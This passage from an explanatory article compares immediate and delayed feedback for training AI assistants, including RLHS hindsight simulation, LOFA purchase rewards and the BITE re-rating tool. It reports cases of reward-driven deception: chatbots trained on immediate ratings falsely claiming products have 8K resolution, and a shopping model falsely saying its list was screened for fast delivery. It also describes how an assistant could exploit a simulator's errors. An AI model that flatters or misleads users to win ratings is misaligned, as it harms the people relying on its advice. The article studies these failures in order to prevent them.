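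This leaves few observations. Distinguishing a success rate of 82% from one of 80% requires 6,000 results for each version. If one user in ten reports back, that means 60,000 conversations with each version.

### Ratings before and after use

Most developers avoid these problems by asking for a rating straight away. The user then has to predict the outcome, and the assistant's answer influences that prediction.

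Suppose an assistant can give a flattering answer or an honest one. Users rate the flattering answer 0.9 immediately and 0.4 after acting on it. They rate the honest answer 0.7 immediately and 0.8 after acting on it. The assistant initially gives each answer half the time, and training uses the usual KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, so the final odds between the two answers are $e^{\text{difference in reward}/0.1}$.

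| Feedback used in training | Flattering answers | Honest answers | Average rating at once | Average rating after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Immediate | 88% | 12% | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| After use | 2% | 98% | 0.70 | 0.79 |

When a model is trained on immediate feedback, the ratings the developer sees improve while the answers become less useful. Training on later ratings selects the honest policy, even though that policy looks worse at first.

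Missing outcomes can reverse this result. Suppose a share $w$ of users gives a later rating, and the developer substitutes the immediate rating when the later one is missing. The flattering answer then averages $0.9 - 0.5w$ and the honest one $0.7 + 0.1w$, so the honest answer scores higher only if more than a third of users give a later rating.

### Simulating the consequences first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It rests on a distinction between two ways of valuing a conversation:

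$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[\mathrm{EU}(s,z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as which features a television has, and $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation. $\mathrm{EU}(s,z)$ is the benefit the user can expect from what they go on to do. The foresight value averages over $b$, the user's own beliefs about the world. The hindsight value averages over $P_W$, the predictions of a world model, which simulates consequences. The conversation affects both values through what the user decides to do, but it affects only the foresight value through how well the user expects that decision to turn out.

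In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claims that two of the models on offer have it, though none does. Suppose the claim leaves the customer 90% sure that the television they choose is suitable, and that a suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The false answer then has a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 before the purchase, but a hindsight value of −1 once the customer has bought an unsuitable television. An honest answer leads the customer to buy nothing, which is worth 0 either way. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the false answer, which hindsight feedback would penalise.

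The customer may have seen the whole conversation, but its consequences have not happened yet. Lang, Foote and colleagues studied a different problem, in which raters see only part of an episode.

To produce a training label, RLHS goes through these steps:

1. A simulated customer with one firm requirement asks a store's chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, and the customer cannot.
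2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The world model shows the customer the result. With partial hindsight, this is limited information, such as whether the purchased item meets the requirement. With oracle hindsight, it is the full set of information.
4. The customer compares this experience with one at a second store and picks the better service.
5. The chatbot trains on these preferences with PPO or DPO.

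Liang and colleagues also prove that a limited look ahead can be enough. If evaluators see the first $N$ steps of the consequences, the value they miss is at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ per day, evaluators who see 30 days could miss up to 4.1 of a possible 20 points, and those who see 90 days could miss up to 0.19. The bound shrinks quickly because the formula discounts later days heavily, so it is of little use for decisions such as choosing a mortgage, where consequences years later still matter.

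### What the experiments found

Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the world model. For each of three tasks (shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice), the team collected 11,000 preferences and trained small Llama models as the chatbot. They measured true utility as −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

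In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B trained with PPO on immediate feedback had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. With partial hindsight, the rating was 0.41 and the utility was 0.18. DPO on immediate feedback had a less negative utility than PPO, at −0.51. One plausible reason is that PPO keeps generating new answers and so finds more ways to exploit a misleading reward.

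The effect carried over to other tests, although all the training was on shopping. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a collection of benchmarks, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios. Each person received a requirement and questioned one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. One was trained with DPO on immediate feedback from a language model, and the other on partial-hindsight feedback. Participants picked questions from a short menu, received replies prepared in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

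| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A live comparison of immediate ratings would not have revealed the problem. The two assistants' immediate ratings differ by 0.05 points, with a margin of error of almost 0.3, but their ratings after the outcome differ by more than a point. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

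This is good evidence that early ratings can mislead, because real people gave both sets of ratings. But the purchases were imaginary, and the study took about five minutes per person. Each product also either had the required feature or did not, while the consequences of health or career advice are rarely that clear.

### Whether the simulation has to be accurate

Liang and colleagues argue that RLHS can work despite errors in the world model, as long as the model's input excludes the chatbot's side of the conversation. The chatbot then cannot change the simulated facts by misdescribing them.

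Hindsight feedback removes the reward for lying about a product, but an assistant can still gain reward by recommending whatever the simulator overrates. Suppose a sleep supplement helps 30% of users, while seeing a doctor helps 60%. If the simulator is right about doctors but predicts that the supplement helps 90%, hindsight feedback will train the assistant to recommend the supplement, even if the assistant says nothing false about it.

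The published tests barely cover this weakness. When the team replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, which simulates outcomes less accurately, PPO still reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model. But the tests had a table of every product's features, which made the facts behind each outcome easy to check, and no such table exists for a simulated illness or job search.

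The team also checked whether their simulated customer behaved like people. Thirty participants judged each of ten scenarios, and the model's preference matched the majority in all ten. With only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 74%. Majority votes also hide differences between people. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested a language model on the harder task of predicting individual buyers' choices between descriptions, after showing it some of each buyer's earlier choices. The model was right 61.6% of the time, which the paper describes as too low to replace human evaluation.

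Even an accurate outcome can be incomplete. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but a chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, which the customer bought. The true utility was 770/950 ≈ 0.81, but a customer who learns only about the product they bought has no reason to complain. Real buyers are usually in the same position, so waiting for their feedback would not reveal the omission either.

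A simulator's training method can also make it less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted the results of a simulated robot's push. Training it on a truthful judge's comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions. Training on the outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points. The experiment shows only that this can happen, but it is a reason to fit a world model to recorded outcomes rather than preferences.

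### Completed purchases as reward

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used real purchases instead of simulated ones. (This is a different Zhang from the ones in earlier sections.) Their method, LOFA, trains on logs from Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. The policy reads a logged conversation, the user's profile and the search results, and then ranks up to ten products. If the product that the customer bought is in position $k$, the reward is

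$$R = \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

The reward is 1 if the product is ranked first, 0.63 if it is second and 0.29 if it is tenth. It is 0 if the list omits the product and −1 if the answer is badly formatted. After GRPO on this reward, a second stage trains the policy on users' reactions during the conversation.

In the test sessions, the policy, Qwen3-8B, ranked the purchased product first 26.8% of the time before training, 41.1% after the purchase stage and 42.1% after both stages. Without the ranking reward, the purchase stage reached only 27.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from the purchases.

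These purchases are a sparse reward, because LOFA does not use data on whether customers kept what they bought. The test was also entirely offline. Customers had chosen among products an earlier assistant showed them, so a policy that ranks a better product first gets less reward for it. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether real customers buy more, or are happier, with the trained assistant.

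For the purchase stage, the team kept only the 7,001 sessions that ended in a purchase, which overrepresents customers who buy readily. Suppose half of customers know roughly what they want and buy in 40% of sessions, while the other half need careful advice and buy in 10%. The first group would then make up 80% of the training data. The selection also removes sessions in which the customer was right to buy nothing, so the assistant can never learn from this reward to say that none of the products fits. In RLHS, by contrast, buying nothing scores higher than an unsuitable purchase.

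A purchase reflects the seller's aim as well as the buyer's. Liu describes the goal of such training as higher conversion and product uptake, but buyers may prefer to spend less, buy elsewhere or wait. Suppose one assistant persuades 30% of users to buy and 40% of those buyers return the product, while another persuades 20% and 10% of those buyers return it. A reward based only on purchases favours the first assistant. If a kept product counts as 1, a returned one as −1 and no purchase as 0, the second assistant scores higher, with 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.16 per user against 0.30 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.06 for the first.

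One of LOFA's successful examples shows why later outcomes matter. A customer wanted only outfits that could arrive the same day, but the original assistant offered several that were listed in the log as arriving the next day. The trained model again recommended outfits from at least two of the same brands, this time with a claim that the list had been screened for fast delivery. An AI judge rated the request as resolved. If the outfits arrived the next day, the customer would not consider it resolved, but neither the purchase reward nor the judge's rating would reflect that.

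### Asking the same users again

A developer can also ask users for a second rating after they have acted on an answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) proposed this and presented a browser extension for it called BITE. When a conversation concerns one of nine topics, such as travel or shopping, BITE asks for an immediate rating. It then monitors the user's Gmail for a related message, such as a booking confirmation. When one appears, BITE shows the original conversation and asks whether the user would now rate it differently. Browsing history stays on the user's computer unless they agree to share the part from between the two ratings.

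The current version of the paper reports a small test in which eight people used BITE for two weeks. They had 182 recorded conversations and rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours later. Trust changed in 40 of those 71, falling in 32. One participant had told colleagues what an assistant said about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

Of the five measures, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and it would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five measures. Homework made up 69% of the recorded conversations, so the test barely covered the purchases and travel plans that motivated the design. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on the second ratings, so it is still unknown whether those ratings make a better reward.

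The trigger also misses many outcomes. BITE requires more than half of all the distinct words in the email and the conversation to appear in both. If an email has 100 distinct words and the conversation has 300, that share cannot exceed a third, even if the conversation contains every word in the email. A short booking confirmation would therefore never trigger a question about a long planning session. A matching email also does not prove that the user followed the advice.

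Later ratings have their own biases. A user may blame good advice for a bad outcome that was due to chance, or remember doubting an answer they trusted at the time. Showing users the original conversation helps them remember it but does not remove hindsight bias.

### Choosing a signal

Waiting is the best choice when results arrive quickly. Users of Cursor's Composer typically respond within an hour of an edit, so the policy has changed little by the time the results arrive. In a live comparison, Cursor found that training on this feedback increased the persistence of the agent's edits in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents work longer on their own.

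For slower outcomes, a developer can sometimes avoid the wait by using old cases whose results are already known. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to predict past events while hiding any information that appeared after the moment of prediction. A model can learn to predict outcomes from old conversations in the same way, but those conversations cover only the advice an earlier policy gave.

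Such a predictor can provide an early reward, as long as the relationship between the early signs and the later outcome doesn't change. Suppose 30% of customers say thanks, and 90% of them keep their purchase, compared with 70% of the rest. Overall, 76% keep it. A new policy adds a warm closing line, and 60% of customers now say thanks, but the same customers keep their purchases as before. The predictor's estimate rises to 82%, while the true figure is still 76%. The problem shows most clearly among customers who say thanks, of whom only 80% now keep their purchase, down from 90%.

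Predictors can also lose accuracy during training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) used a model to predict how well proposed changes to a training program would work. When the researchers never updated this model, its feedback was useful at first but became less reliable as the policy changed. They found this by running four new proposals in each of 60 test situations at every checkpoint and comparing the real rewards with the predicted ones.

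Optimising a proxy can even make the outcome worse. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) simulates a food wholesaler that an agent runs for 90 days. Customers who receive incomplete deliveries order less in the following weeks. Optimising a daily score for restocking individual items improved that score but lowered the 90-day result. The reward here is profit, not human judgement, but satisfaction ratings taken after every conversation could fail in the same way.

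Some losses would fall after day 90, so the final score also includes a deduction of 30% of the value of the orders that the business is likely to lose over the next 28 days. If a customer's weekly orders have dropped from $1,000 to $600, the deduction is 4 × $400 × 0.3 = $480. A developer who cannot wait for every return or complaint could similarly subtract an estimate of those still to come.

| Choice | Main cost | Sign that the signal no longer tracks the outcome |
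|---|---|---|
| Wait for the outcome | Delay, few results, and data from an old policy | The share of episodes with a known outcome changes, or purchases and returns rise together |
| Predict it from early signs | A set of older episodes with known outcomes, and regular refitting | Predictions exceed real results for the newest policy |
| Simulate it | A world model, extra computation, and checks against real cases | Simulated results improve but real ones do not, or the policy increasingly recommends one type of action |
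| Ask again later | Users' time, privacy, and low response rates | Second ratings diverge from objective results, or the people who respond differ from those who do not |

Checking for any of these signs requires real outcomes that were not used in training. A developer can get them by paying a small random group of users to report what happened. These reports are too few and too slow to train on, but they can show when a faster signal no longer predicts real outcomes.
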